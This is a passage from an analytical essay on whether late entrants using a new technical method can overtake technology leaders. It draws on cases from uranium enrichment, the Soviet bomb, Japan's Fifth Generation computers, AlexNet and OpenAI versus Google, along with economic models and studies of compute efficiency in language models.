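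The United States had tried the better method, the centrifuge, first. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research by R. Scott Kemp showing that the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as diffusion in 1941. All the centrifuge work went to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, who could not get the machines to run reliably, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944. Diffusion did work, but according to *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), the Oak Ridge plant employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

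The Soviet Union also began with diffusion plants but kept working on centrifuges. In the early 1950s, a group that included two captured scientists, the German Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, solved the problems that Beams could not. They stood the spinning cylinder on the tip of a needle, held it loosely so that it could balance itself, and drove it with an electromagnetic field. Kemp argues that engineers had known the necessary techniques since before the Manhattan Project, so Beams could have built a working machine. If that is right, the United States, then the leader, missed its chance to develop the centrifuge first because it gave all the work to one laboratory and stopped when that laboratory got stuck.

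Even though centrifuges were so much better, they took decades to replace gaseous diffusion in the Soviet Union. The government decided in 1955 to build a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges, and the first large plant followed in 1962–64 (Bukharin, 2004, *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*). The last Soviet diffusion equipment shut down around 1990. By then, electricity use had fallen about tenfold while capacity had doubled or tripled, so each unit of enrichment used a twentieth to a thirtieth as much electricity as before. Bukharin estimates that Russian enrichment cost perhaps $20 a unit in the early 2000s, compared with about $70 in the United States, though cheap labour and power account for some of the difference.

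Two Western European groups entered the uranium enrichment market with different methods. The United States had been the only Western supplier, but in 1974 it temporarily stopped taking orders. Eurodif, a French-led company, opened a plant in 1978 that used diffusion, the American process, which was proven but needed a lot of electricity. Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German partners, used centrifuges. Eurodif's successor replaced the diffusion plant with centrifuges in 2011, and Urenco is now the world's second-largest supplier, after Russia's Rosatom.

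The Americans knew about the new design early. Zippe spent 1958 and 1959 at Beams's university showing how to build it. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes an American programme that eventually produced the best centrifuges in the world but failed to commercialise them. In 2008 the United States still had one of the last two diffusion plants in operation. It was slow to adopt the better method largely because it had already paid for its diffusion plants, whereas a newcomer would have to pay for a new plant whichever method it chose.

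Later programmes avoided most of the first one's cost. Kemp describes a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Kemp, who studied 21 national centrifuge programmes, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that newer manufacturing tools have removed the technical barrier, but that a state still has to know how to run a research programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

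Some of these programmes developed the centrifuge independently. Others copied it once it had worked, as Pakistan did after the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs from Urenco.

### The Soviet bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb shows how quickly a determined follower can move by copying. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. According to Awesome Stories' *Soviet Union Tests Its First Nuclear Bomb*, American officials had not expected a Soviet test before 1953, and British officials had not expected one before 1954.

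Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the Soviet device as a near copy of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Its builders worked from detailed descriptions supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy inside the Manhattan Project, so they could skip much of the search for a design. Denain and Wu expect an AI developer who learns what worked at the frontier to save effort in the same way.

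Espionage gave the Soviet Union a blueprint, but its project still needed an industry much like the American one to make plutonium. Soviet designers also had to check the stolen information for themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons*. The Nuclear Museum dates their first satisfactory production reactor to the autumn of 1948. By then more than three of the four years had passed, and the test came less than a year later.

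The Soviet Union went on to improve the bomb design it had copied. In 1951 it tested a bomb that, according to Weapons and Warfare, weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and had twice its force. Comparing the bomb project with the centrifuge is a little unfair to both, since the bomb builders were working in an emergency and the centrifuge builders were improving a factory process. Still, the copyists matched the leader in four years at great expense, while the centrifuge builders took much longer but produced a method that even small states could afford.

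### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a project that Watkins calls an attempt to leapfrog Western computing in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Japanese companies were already catching up in shipbuilding, steel and semiconductors. The ministry wanted them to develop a new kind of computer instead of making better versions of American ones.

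An ordinary program lists the steps a computer should carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can find that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother without separate instructions for the search. The project's statement, *Aim of the Project*, treats this kind of inference as the central function of future computers. Because a machine can try many lines of reasoning at the same time, the engineers combined logic programming with parallel hardware, which uses many processors at once.

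The ministry set up a central institute, ICOT, with staff from the Japanese computer manufacturers. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors, and a total cost of about ¥54 billion over 11 years. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) converts this to about $417 million, or roughly $38 million a year, and counts around 100 young engineers on the project. *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the annual spending at less than 1% of the research budget of the electronics and communications equipment industry, so the project was small for a country as wealthy as Japan.

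ICOT largely delivered the machines it had promised, and when the project ended in 1992 they were the fastest of their kind. But ordinary processors from companies such as Intel and Sun had also been improving, and eventually ran faster than ICOT's special hardware.

It is hard for a specialized machine to stay ahead of a mass-market product. If the machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, its advantage is gone after 1.5 × log₂(10) years, or about five. To keep the advantage, its makers would have to improve it at the same rate with far fewer customers to pay for the work.

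The different route made the leaders' experience less valuable, but it also cut the Japanese engineers off from the leaders' continuing progress, a problem Celera never faced. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* blames the project's failure on pursuing technical superiority at the expense of general use. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) also calls the project a commercial failure, but credits it with an important contribution to the theory of running logic programs in parallel.

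ICOT's early success with prototypes gave little indication of how the project would turn out. It built working single-processor machines before the parallel ones, as a test of whether special hardware could run logic programs. But the outcome depended on whether anyone would still need special hardware ten years later.

In the 1990s the ministry moved on to a neural network project with similar funding. This time it chose the method that would later dominate AI, but about twenty years too early.

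### AlexNet and two graphics cards

Neural networks fell out of favour with most AI researchers in the early 1970s. Interest in them revived in the 1980s, and Yann LeCun used them to recognise handwritten digits, but they could not consistently beat other methods. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, says they lacked large amounts of training data and cheap computing power.

Other people supplied the data and computing power that neural networks needed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled by paid online workers. Nvidia, which made graphics chips for video games, released software in 2007 that let programmers use those chips for general calculations. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics chips can do many of these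 multiplications at once.

From 2010, Li's group ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got a photograph wrong if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The established methods described each image with features researchers had designed by hand, such as patterns of edges, and then learned to tell the categories apart. Progress was slow, and after two years the best error rate was 25.8%.

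Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet competition in 2012 with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their program, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern wherever it appears. Training sets the weights and so determines which patterns the network detects. Early layers detect edges and colours, and later layers combine them into larger shapes.

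AlexNet had 60 million weights. Krizhevsky's final training run took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for about $500 each, in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Even including the year or so he had spent adjusting and retraining the network, the whole effort was tiny. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4% using only the contest's own training images and 15.3% with extra ones, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

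Before the team's work, other researchers had invented the convolutional network and trained one successfully on graphics cards. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won four image recognition contests with such a network in 2011, but those contests used smaller sets of images, and most of the field took little notice. ImageNet was large enough to show what the method could do, and its results were hard to dispute because every team faced the same test.

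The established groups then switched quickly. Only one team entered a deep neural network in 2012. A year later, the vast majority of entries used them, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) puts the share at nearly all by 2014. The Toronto team's method had won, but the team led the contest as outsiders for only one round. Another company won in 2013, and Google bought the start-up that Hinton and the two students had founded.

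Computer vision researchers could switch to neural networks within a year because the method was public and a graphics card cost a few hundred dollars. They also had little equipment to replace, unlike uranium enrichers that had built gaseous diffusion plants.

### OpenAI against Google and DeepMind

Sutskever went to work for Google and then helped found OpenAI in December 2015. DeepMind had been working on general AI since 2010, and Google had owned it since 2014. In 2017 DeepMind spent about $440 million. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its total costs, according to its tax filing.

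DeepMind was best known for training systems by reinforcement learning in games, and its program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Google had a separate AI group, Google Brain, and some of its researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017. OpenAI used their design to predict text at larger and larger scale. This was a smaller departure than the centrifuge or AlexNet, because the leader, Google, had invented the main component. OpenAI bet that a simple objective and far more computing power would produce broad abilities, which many researchers doubted.

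Testing the idea cost very little at first. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on eight graphics processors for a month, which would cost about $12,000 at $2 an hour per processor. The model learned mostly by predicting the text of books, and after further training it set records on nine of the twelve language tests OpenAI tried. GPT-2, released in 2019, had more than ten times as many weights and wrote passable paragraphs. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July.

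GPT-3, in 2020, used nearly 4,000 times the compute of the first GPT model, and outside estimates put the cost of the training run at around $5 million. By then OpenAI had better grounds for spending the money, because Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown earlier that year that prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11%, so researchers could use small runs to predict the result of a large one.

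OpenAI's lead lasted about eighteen months if unreleased models count, and more than three years if they don't. In December 2021 DeepMind described Gopher, a language model that beat GPT-3 on most of the tests it compared. But DeepMind did not release Gopher, and Google also kept its best language models largely to itself. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers treated it as an emergency. The company merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 and announced its Gemini models that December. In February 2024, eleven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released the largest Gemini model, which had broadly similar benchmark scores. Late in 2025 Gemini 3 did well enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an emergency at OpenAI.

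Google returned to the front because it already had nearly everything the new approach required, including its own AI chips, the data and many of the researchers who had developed the transformer. It had been slow to commit to the approach and to release products. Once it committed, OpenAI's experience kept OpenAI ahead for a year or two. OpenAI still benefited more from its lead than Celera had, because it used the time to win customers and raise enough money to stay at the frontier after Google caught up.

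### What a handful of cases can prove

The successful entrants used hardware that others had developed. AlexNet and OpenAI both used processors that a large industry was improving for its own reasons, and Celera bought its sequencing machines from a sister company. The Fifth Generation engineers built their own hardware and lost. Using other companies' hardware may have helped, but these cases were chosen because they are famous, so they are a biased sample.

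Suppose 200 late entrants try a different method and 10 of them catch up, a success rate of 5%. Historians write about 9 of the successes but only 6 of the 190 failures, perhaps because those 6 were unusually expensive. Most failed projects leave nothing that people want to read about. A reader who collects every known case finds 15, of which 9 succeeded, and concludes that a new method works 60% of the time, even though no one has lied.

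The same selection makes it hard to tell which conditions matter. If all nine famous winners had tested their method cheaply beforehand, this would be informative only if most of the losers had not, and the missing records are usually the losers'. OpenAI spent years on a robot hand and on a system that played the video game Dota 2, and closed its robotics team by 2021. If it had backed only robotics, it would probably not appear in a chapter like this one.

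A method that has not succeeded can also do so later. A list of successful methods would have left out the centrifuge in 1944, when it was a failed alternative to diffusion, and neural networks in 2011, when only a minority of computer vision researchers favored them.

A better approach is to choose a class of technologies in advance and record the time gaps between competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did something like this in *Superintelligence* (2014), with a table of the years in which different countries first acquired strategically important technologies. Some of his entries appear below, with the gaps calculated from the dates of the events.

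| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
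| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Bostrom asked whether one AI project might gain a decisive advantage before any other caught up. That depends on how the usual gap between projects compares with how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lead of a few months is enough if the change takes days, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

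The table is less helpful for judging late entrants on a different route, because the two superpowers ran most of these races, with enormous budgets and broadly similar methods. The gaps also depend on when the second country began trying seriously. The Soviet bomb project became a crash programme only after Hiroshima, so the 49-month gap partly reflects a late start. For countries further down the list, a blank entry could mean that the country tried and failed or that it never wanted the technology.

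Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took up Bostrom's question for a world in which AI improves more gradually. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued from historical analogies that a leader could still pull decisively ahead. His argument requires leads of a few years to be reasonably common, so he asked other researchers and forum readers for examples of projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitor, excluding niches in which nobody else wanted to compete. He said solid statistics would be best.

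Readers offered only anecdotes about long technological leads. One suggested Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s and lost its advantage when companies began making such machines in large numbers. Another suggested Google's search engine. Others doubted whether long leads meant much. The United States was decades ahead in sending people to the Moon largely because its rivals had stopped trying, and some companies keep better products because their competitors are badly run. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a project is far ahead or is pursuing something nobody else finds worthwhile.

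Three-year leads do occur, but nobody in that discussion could say how often. Kokotajlo later pointed out another problem with using old examples. If most new ideas are public and the whole field speeds up, a lead shrinks when measured in time. If everyone began to progress three times as fast, a follower three years behind would need only one year to cover the same ground.

Kemp's study of 21 centrifuge programmes comes closer to a proper base rate because it includes countries that struggled. It suggests that most states with a competent research organisation can repeat a cheap method after someone else has shown that it works. It cannot show how many inventors tried to enrich uranium by another new method and failed.

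Individual cases can test sweeping claims, but they can't show how likely the next attempt is to succeed. AlexNet disproves the claim that a small team can never beat a large field, and the Fifth Generation project shows that public money and good coordination don't guarantee a useful result. Estimating the odds would require listing entrants before their results are known and then following all of them. The ten teams that SPRIND selected in July 2026 would be a good start, provided someone keeps track of the ones that fail.

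## When does economic theory expect a follower to overtake the leader?

Economic models can show what has to be true for a follower to overtake the leader, but they can't give the odds of it happening either. In some models a tiny lead is enough to win, while in others a long lead causes the leader to fall behind. These results differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about secrecy, experience and the cost of switching.

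### Why a small lead can settle a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms, one with a slight head start, competing for a single patent. Each firm pays the same amount per month for research, and its chance of making the discovery rises with the research it has already done. The patent is valuable enough to cover the cost of one research programme, but not of two that both run to the end.

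In this model the late firm gives up immediately, however short the head start. Both firms' research programmes lose money at first, when a discovery is unlikely, and become more worthwhile as the firms gain experience. The early firm always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival that never quits. At that point the late firm would still lose money by continuing. It can foresee this, so it never enters, even though it might have won by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the usual mathematical symbol for a very small amount.

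The result holds only if the follower has no way to become the favourite. If the work has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, a lucky follower may finish the preliminary invention first. This can improve the follower's prospects so much that the old leader quits.

Secrecy also gives the follower a chance to catch up. In another version of the model, the firms have to complete a fixed number of steps, and neither can see what the other does in a period until that period ends. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, because even if it takes two steps, it will still be behind when the leader finds out and can respond. A follower one step behind can draw level by taking two steps in a period when the leader takes only one.

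In an example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, or each has an even chance if they are level.

If the leader always took the cheap single step, the follower would pay 20 to sprint for an even chance of 100. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader takes the single step 40% of the time, which makes sprinting worth 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0 to the follower, the same as quitting. The follower quits 76% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between the single step and the sprint. They end up level in about 10% of such races, and the follower wins half of those.

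The shorter the delay in finding out about a rival's progress, the smaller the gap a follower can close. With no delay, a tiny head start decides the race. A bigger prize makes a follower compete harder if it is one step behind, but not if it is two steps behind.

For an AI laboratory, the delay is the time between its method starting to work and the leaders finding out and responding. A laboratory that publishes early loses much of that time.

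But two of the assumptions fit AI poorly. A patent race has one prize, whereas second place in AI has been valuable enough for Google to keep competing after OpenAI passed it. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that both firms are equally good at research. That describes a follower that uses the leader's approach and has no special advantage, but an entrant using a different approach is betting that its method is better.

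### Why experience can hold the leader back

In 1700 average income in the Netherlands was about one and a half times that in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain such reversals by distinguishing two kinds of technological change. Most of the time people improve a familiar technology through practice, which favours whoever has practised most. Occasionally a breakthrough makes everyone start again. The Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade and saw little to gain from spinning cotton, so the poorer English took it up.

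In the model, a new technology is more productive than the old one when workers are equally experienced with both, but beginners using it produce less than experts using the old one. Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 100 units with the old method, and a beginner in either country makes 60 with the new one. At a wage of 20, a unit costs the leader's firms 0.20 with the old method and 0.33 with the new, so they don't switch. In the lagging country, the wage is 10 and a worker makes only 40 units with the old method, so a unit costs 0.25. Switching to the new method lowers that to 0.17, below the leader's 0.20. The lagging country's productivity then rises quickly, because people learn fastest when a method is new to them. The leader has little left to learn about the old method, so the follower can eventually overtake the leader.

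Brezis and colleagues list four requirements for a follower to overtake the leader. The wage gap between the two must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much more productive than the old one.

A further assumption explains why the leading country doesn't anticipate the problem and invest early. Knowledge gained by one firm spreads to every firm in the same country, so a firm that switched first would bear the losses while the others learned from it. Each firm does better by waiting, even though the country would do better if they all switched. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could pay firms to switch.

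This part of the argument is weaker when applied to a single company. A frontier developer keeps much of what it learns from its own experiments, and it can put a small team on a new method while everyone else continues with the old one. It does face a disincentive similar to the high wage, because researchers and chips assigned to an unproven method could otherwise be improving one that already works.

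Established companies also have their own reason to be slow, which economists call the replacement effect. A new product partly replaces profits they already earn, so they gain less from it than a newcomer would. Brezis and colleagues summarise two earlier results. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that an established company still innovates first if everyone knows what research will produce. Jennifer Reinganum showed that it may try less hard than its rivals when the outcome is uncertain. New AI methods are highly uncertain, so Reinganum's result seems more relevant.

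### How an inferior method can stay ahead

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people use them. They improve because users discover faults, suppliers produce better parts, and more people learn the necessary skills. *Path Dependence* adds that users may benefit directly from each other's choices, as a railway does when connecting lines have the same gauge.

Suppose method A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each user, while method B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first user picks A, which raises its value to 11, so the next user picks A too. After ten users, A is worth 20 and B is still worth 8. If all ten had chosen B, it would now be worth 38, but no single user had a reason to go first. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have persuaded the first user to choose B, but after ten users have chosen A, it would take more than 12.

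The main model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) adds chance. Half of the users naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If a natural preference is worth 4 points and each earlier user adds half a point, a lead of more than 8 users outweighs the preference, and everyone from then on chooses the method that is ahead. Which method gets that lead first depends on who happened to arrive early. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), calls this outcome lock-in and warns that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not reverse it.

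Arthur's examples include the petrol engine, which he thinks gained its decisive lead over steam in American cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. The study's conclusion is about a design on paper, and Arthur advises caution about such claims.

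Arthur assumes in his model that nobody owns either method or tries to influence the outcome. In practice, an investor who owns part of a promising method can pay for its early losses, as the backers of AMI Labs are doing. For this reason, some economists doubt that serious lock-in is common. Arthur also notes that if both methods eventually stop improving, they may share the market.

The transformer's present lead in AI doesn't prove that it was the best starting point, because years of work on chips, software and training techniques have gone into it. Lock-in is therefore encouraging for late entrants in one respect, since a better method may not have received similar attention. But it also makes catching up harder, because any such method now has to compete against everything that people have built around the transformer.

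### Entering when the technology changes

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that a change of technology gives latecomers a window of opportunity. Lee (2019), in *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging*, summarises the advantages they saw. The new industry does not yet have specialised equipment, so production is small and a newcomer doesn't need a huge factory. Knowledge is not yet confined to particular companies, so skilled people can still acquire it. Latecomers also have no money invested in the old technology.

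Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim tested the idea on six South Korean industries in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging* (2001). They found that makers of consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools followed the leaders' path but moved along it faster. Makers of cars and memory chips followed it but skipped stages, and only the mobile phone industry created a new path.

*Making a Technological Catch-up* (Lee, 2005) describes how Samsung skipped stages in memory chips. The Korean government thought companies should begin with chips that stored about 1,000 bits. Samsung went straight to 64,000-bit chips in the early 1980s, as the industry was moving up from 16,000. Skipping stages saved time, but Samsung was still making the same kind of chip as the leaders.

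In mobile phones, the Korean government chose a digital system called CDMA, which promised to fit more calls into the available radio frequencies. American networks were mostly analogue at the time, and Europe used a different digital standard. Samsung and LG had strong reservations, but the government went ahead, partly because it thought following an established standard would never reduce the gap. It made CDMA a national research project in 1989 and the national standard in 1993. However, the core technology came from Qualcomm, an American company, under a contract signed in 1991.

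Lee says a latecomer who takes a new path risks picking the wrong technology, or picking the right one and finding no customers. In mobile phones, a national standard dealt with the risk of finding no customers. In high-definition television, Korean companies reduced the risk of picking the wrong technology by working on several possible American digital standards at once, dividing them among themselves. Lee, Lim and Song (2004), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, also credit the companies' close monitoring of how the standard was developing. The Japanese leaders had invested heavily in analogue high-definition television and resisted when their government tried to move to digital in 1994.

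Lee concludes that a latecomer can't overtake the leader by imitation alone, but the evidence from the six industries supports this only modestly. One industry took a new path, using borrowed technology, and three made progress on the old path. Lee also defines catching up as closing much of the gap in market share, and low wages can help a company do that without matching the leader's technology.

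The Korean evidence that outside help matters is stronger. Lim (2016), in *Catch-up and leapfrogging in six sectors in the 1980s and 1990s*, reports that companies entered these industries by collaborating with foreign firms, and that important research projects combined public and private work in every industry except cars. Lee adds that outside help works only if a latecomer already has research skills of its own, because a subsidy achieves little if a company doesn't know how to do research.

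### Which theories support the five conditions

The five conditions that Celera's case suggested also follow from these theories, though some have much better support than others.

| Condition | Support | What the support assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's experience helps little on the new route | Brezis and colleagues; Perez and Soete | The new technology makes everyone start again |
| The entrant can buy or borrow what it needs | Perez and Soete; the Korean industries | Owners of the knowledge and parts will share or sell them |
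| The method can be shown to work cheaply | Perez and Soete, indirectly; the two-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues | Early success tells people something about the final result |
| The leader is slow to adopt it | Fudenberg and colleagues; Brezis and colleagues | The leader finds out late, or gains too little at first from switching |
| The goal stays still long enough | Brezis and colleagues; Fudenberg and colleagues | The old method is running out of improvements, or the race has a fixed finish |

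Arthur's model supports the first two conditions by showing what happens when they fail. If the suppliers and skills an entrant needs have all developed around the leader's method, a better method may never get started.

The condition about cheap tests has the weakest support. Perez and Soete argue that entering a young industry is cheap, but a cheap prototype can be a poor predictor of how the technology will perform at full scale. In the two-stage race, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that completing the preliminary invention improves a firm's chances.

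Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A cheap and convincing public test helps an entrant raise money, but the leader can learn from it what to copy. AlexNet's team had this problem in 2012, and its rivals took only a year to switch to its approach. An entrant is better off if it can convince investors privately, or if the leader would have to replace expensive equipment before responding, as the owners of diffusion plants had to.

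### How a better method changes the lag

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the leader's response. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, which is the amount of training compute multiplied by how efficiently the method uses it. An entrant has a share s of the leader's compute and a method m times as efficient, so it has s × m times the leader's effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year, the leader was at the entrant's present level

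lag in months = 12 × ln(1/(s × m)) / ln g

months ago. The figures below are an illustration with g = 10.

| Entrant's share of the leader's compute | Efficiency of its method (leader's = 1) | Lag before the leader adopts the method | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1/10 | 10 | None | 12 months |
| 1/10 | 30 | 6 months ahead | 12 months |
| 1/100 | 10 | 12 months | 24 months |

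A tenfold better method exactly makes up for having a tenth of the compute. A tenfold improvement of the kind SPRIND asked for would therefore still leave a team with a hundredth of the leader's compute a year behind. SPRIND's whole €125 million is worth less than a hundredth of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, so its teams would need much more money from elsewhere even to reach that share. Once the leader adopts the new method too, the lag depends only on the entrant's share of compute, however good the method is.

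The formula doesn't include how long the leader takes to adopt the method, or what the entrant does in the meantime. If the entrant uses that time to raise money and increase its share of compute from a tenth to a third, it trails by about 6 months instead of 12 after the leader adopts the method. OpenAI used its lead over Google in roughly this way.

The formula also treats m as constant. Part of the leader's growth comes from better methods, and an entrant using a very different approach may be unable to adopt many of them. If an entrant starts level with the leader on a tenth of the compute, and its advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold over a year, it ends the year nearly four months behind. The advantage may also depend on model size, so a threefold gain in a small test could be larger or smaller in a full training run.

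Kokotajlo pointed out that the lag also shrinks when the whole field speeds up. With g = 100 instead of 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be 6 months behind instead of 12.

The formula omits data, staff and the cost of failed experiments. That cost is probably the most serious omission for an entrant using a new technical approach, because it has to pay to find out for itself what works.

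## Can a better method make up for less computing power?

The lag formula can't show whether laboratories find methods ten times as efficient as the leader's, or whether a method that efficient in a small test stays that efficient in a full training run. Several recent studies of language models offer evidence on both questions. Neil Thompson of MIT helped write four of them, so the studies are not fully independent, but their findings don't all support the same conclusion.

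### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make the best case that compute decides. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They estimated training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of text fragments in the training data, and then fitted

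log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term, the "secret sauce", measures what one company does better across all its models, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Tenfold more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the other terms can be converted into compute. If the log-odds of a company's models are 0.79 higher than their compute and date predict, its methods raise scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

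On this measure, shared progress between the first and last parts of the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute. The compute used for the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute accounts for 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the developer term 0.3, but 1.3 is lost because GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute and OpenAI's other models would predict. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without superior access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

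The 5,000-fold figure is uncertain, however. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch's list. Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without such estimates. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute still makes the largest contribution.

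That check is also flawed, because it overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute about 18-fold. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. The study's compute figure matches a count of all 671 billion. With the correct count, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. By the study's formula, that difference explains about a quarter of the improvement from 30% to 73%.

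Compute is still a strong predictor of scores across the whole collection, explaining 32% of the variation overall and 45% among major developers. The claim that it explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier is less certain. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, and adding them makes frontier progress look less dependent on scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, models also improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute.

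### What the 61-fold spread measures

Mertens and colleagues measured the developer term against the average small developer. Converted into compute, the largest difference is a 61-fold advantage for an established company. That is far more than a company would need to make up for a tenfold shortage, but it doesn't show that a new entrant could gain such an advantage.

OpenAI is estimated to train models about ten times as efficiently as the average small developer. A new laboratory with that average efficiency and a tenth of OpenAI's compute would therefore have about a hundredth of its effective compute. If OpenAI's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the laboratory would be two years behind, rather than the one year implied by the difference in compute alone. These figures are very rough, because the standard error of the estimate for OpenAI is almost as large as the estimate.

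Nvidia and Microsoft topped the ranking with small models, though neither had the best models overall. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on artificial text, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and distilling it. Training compute usually includes only the small model's own training, so the small model looks more efficient than it would if the larger model's compute were counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer can't use that saving to surpass the model it is distilling.

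Nvidia's rank also depends on model size. When Mertens and colleagues look only at the larger half of the major developers' models, Nvidia falls from first place to last, though this result may rest on very few models. Efficiency also varies almost as much within a company as between companies, so even experienced companies evidently can't achieve their best efficiency at will. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for the developer and the release date.

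An entrant could reproduce some of this advantage, especially if it wants good small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of about 15% fell 50-fold in roughly two years. To reach the frontier, an entrant needs efficiency in large models, where the evidence for a big advantage is much weaker.

### Gains that grow with scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible.

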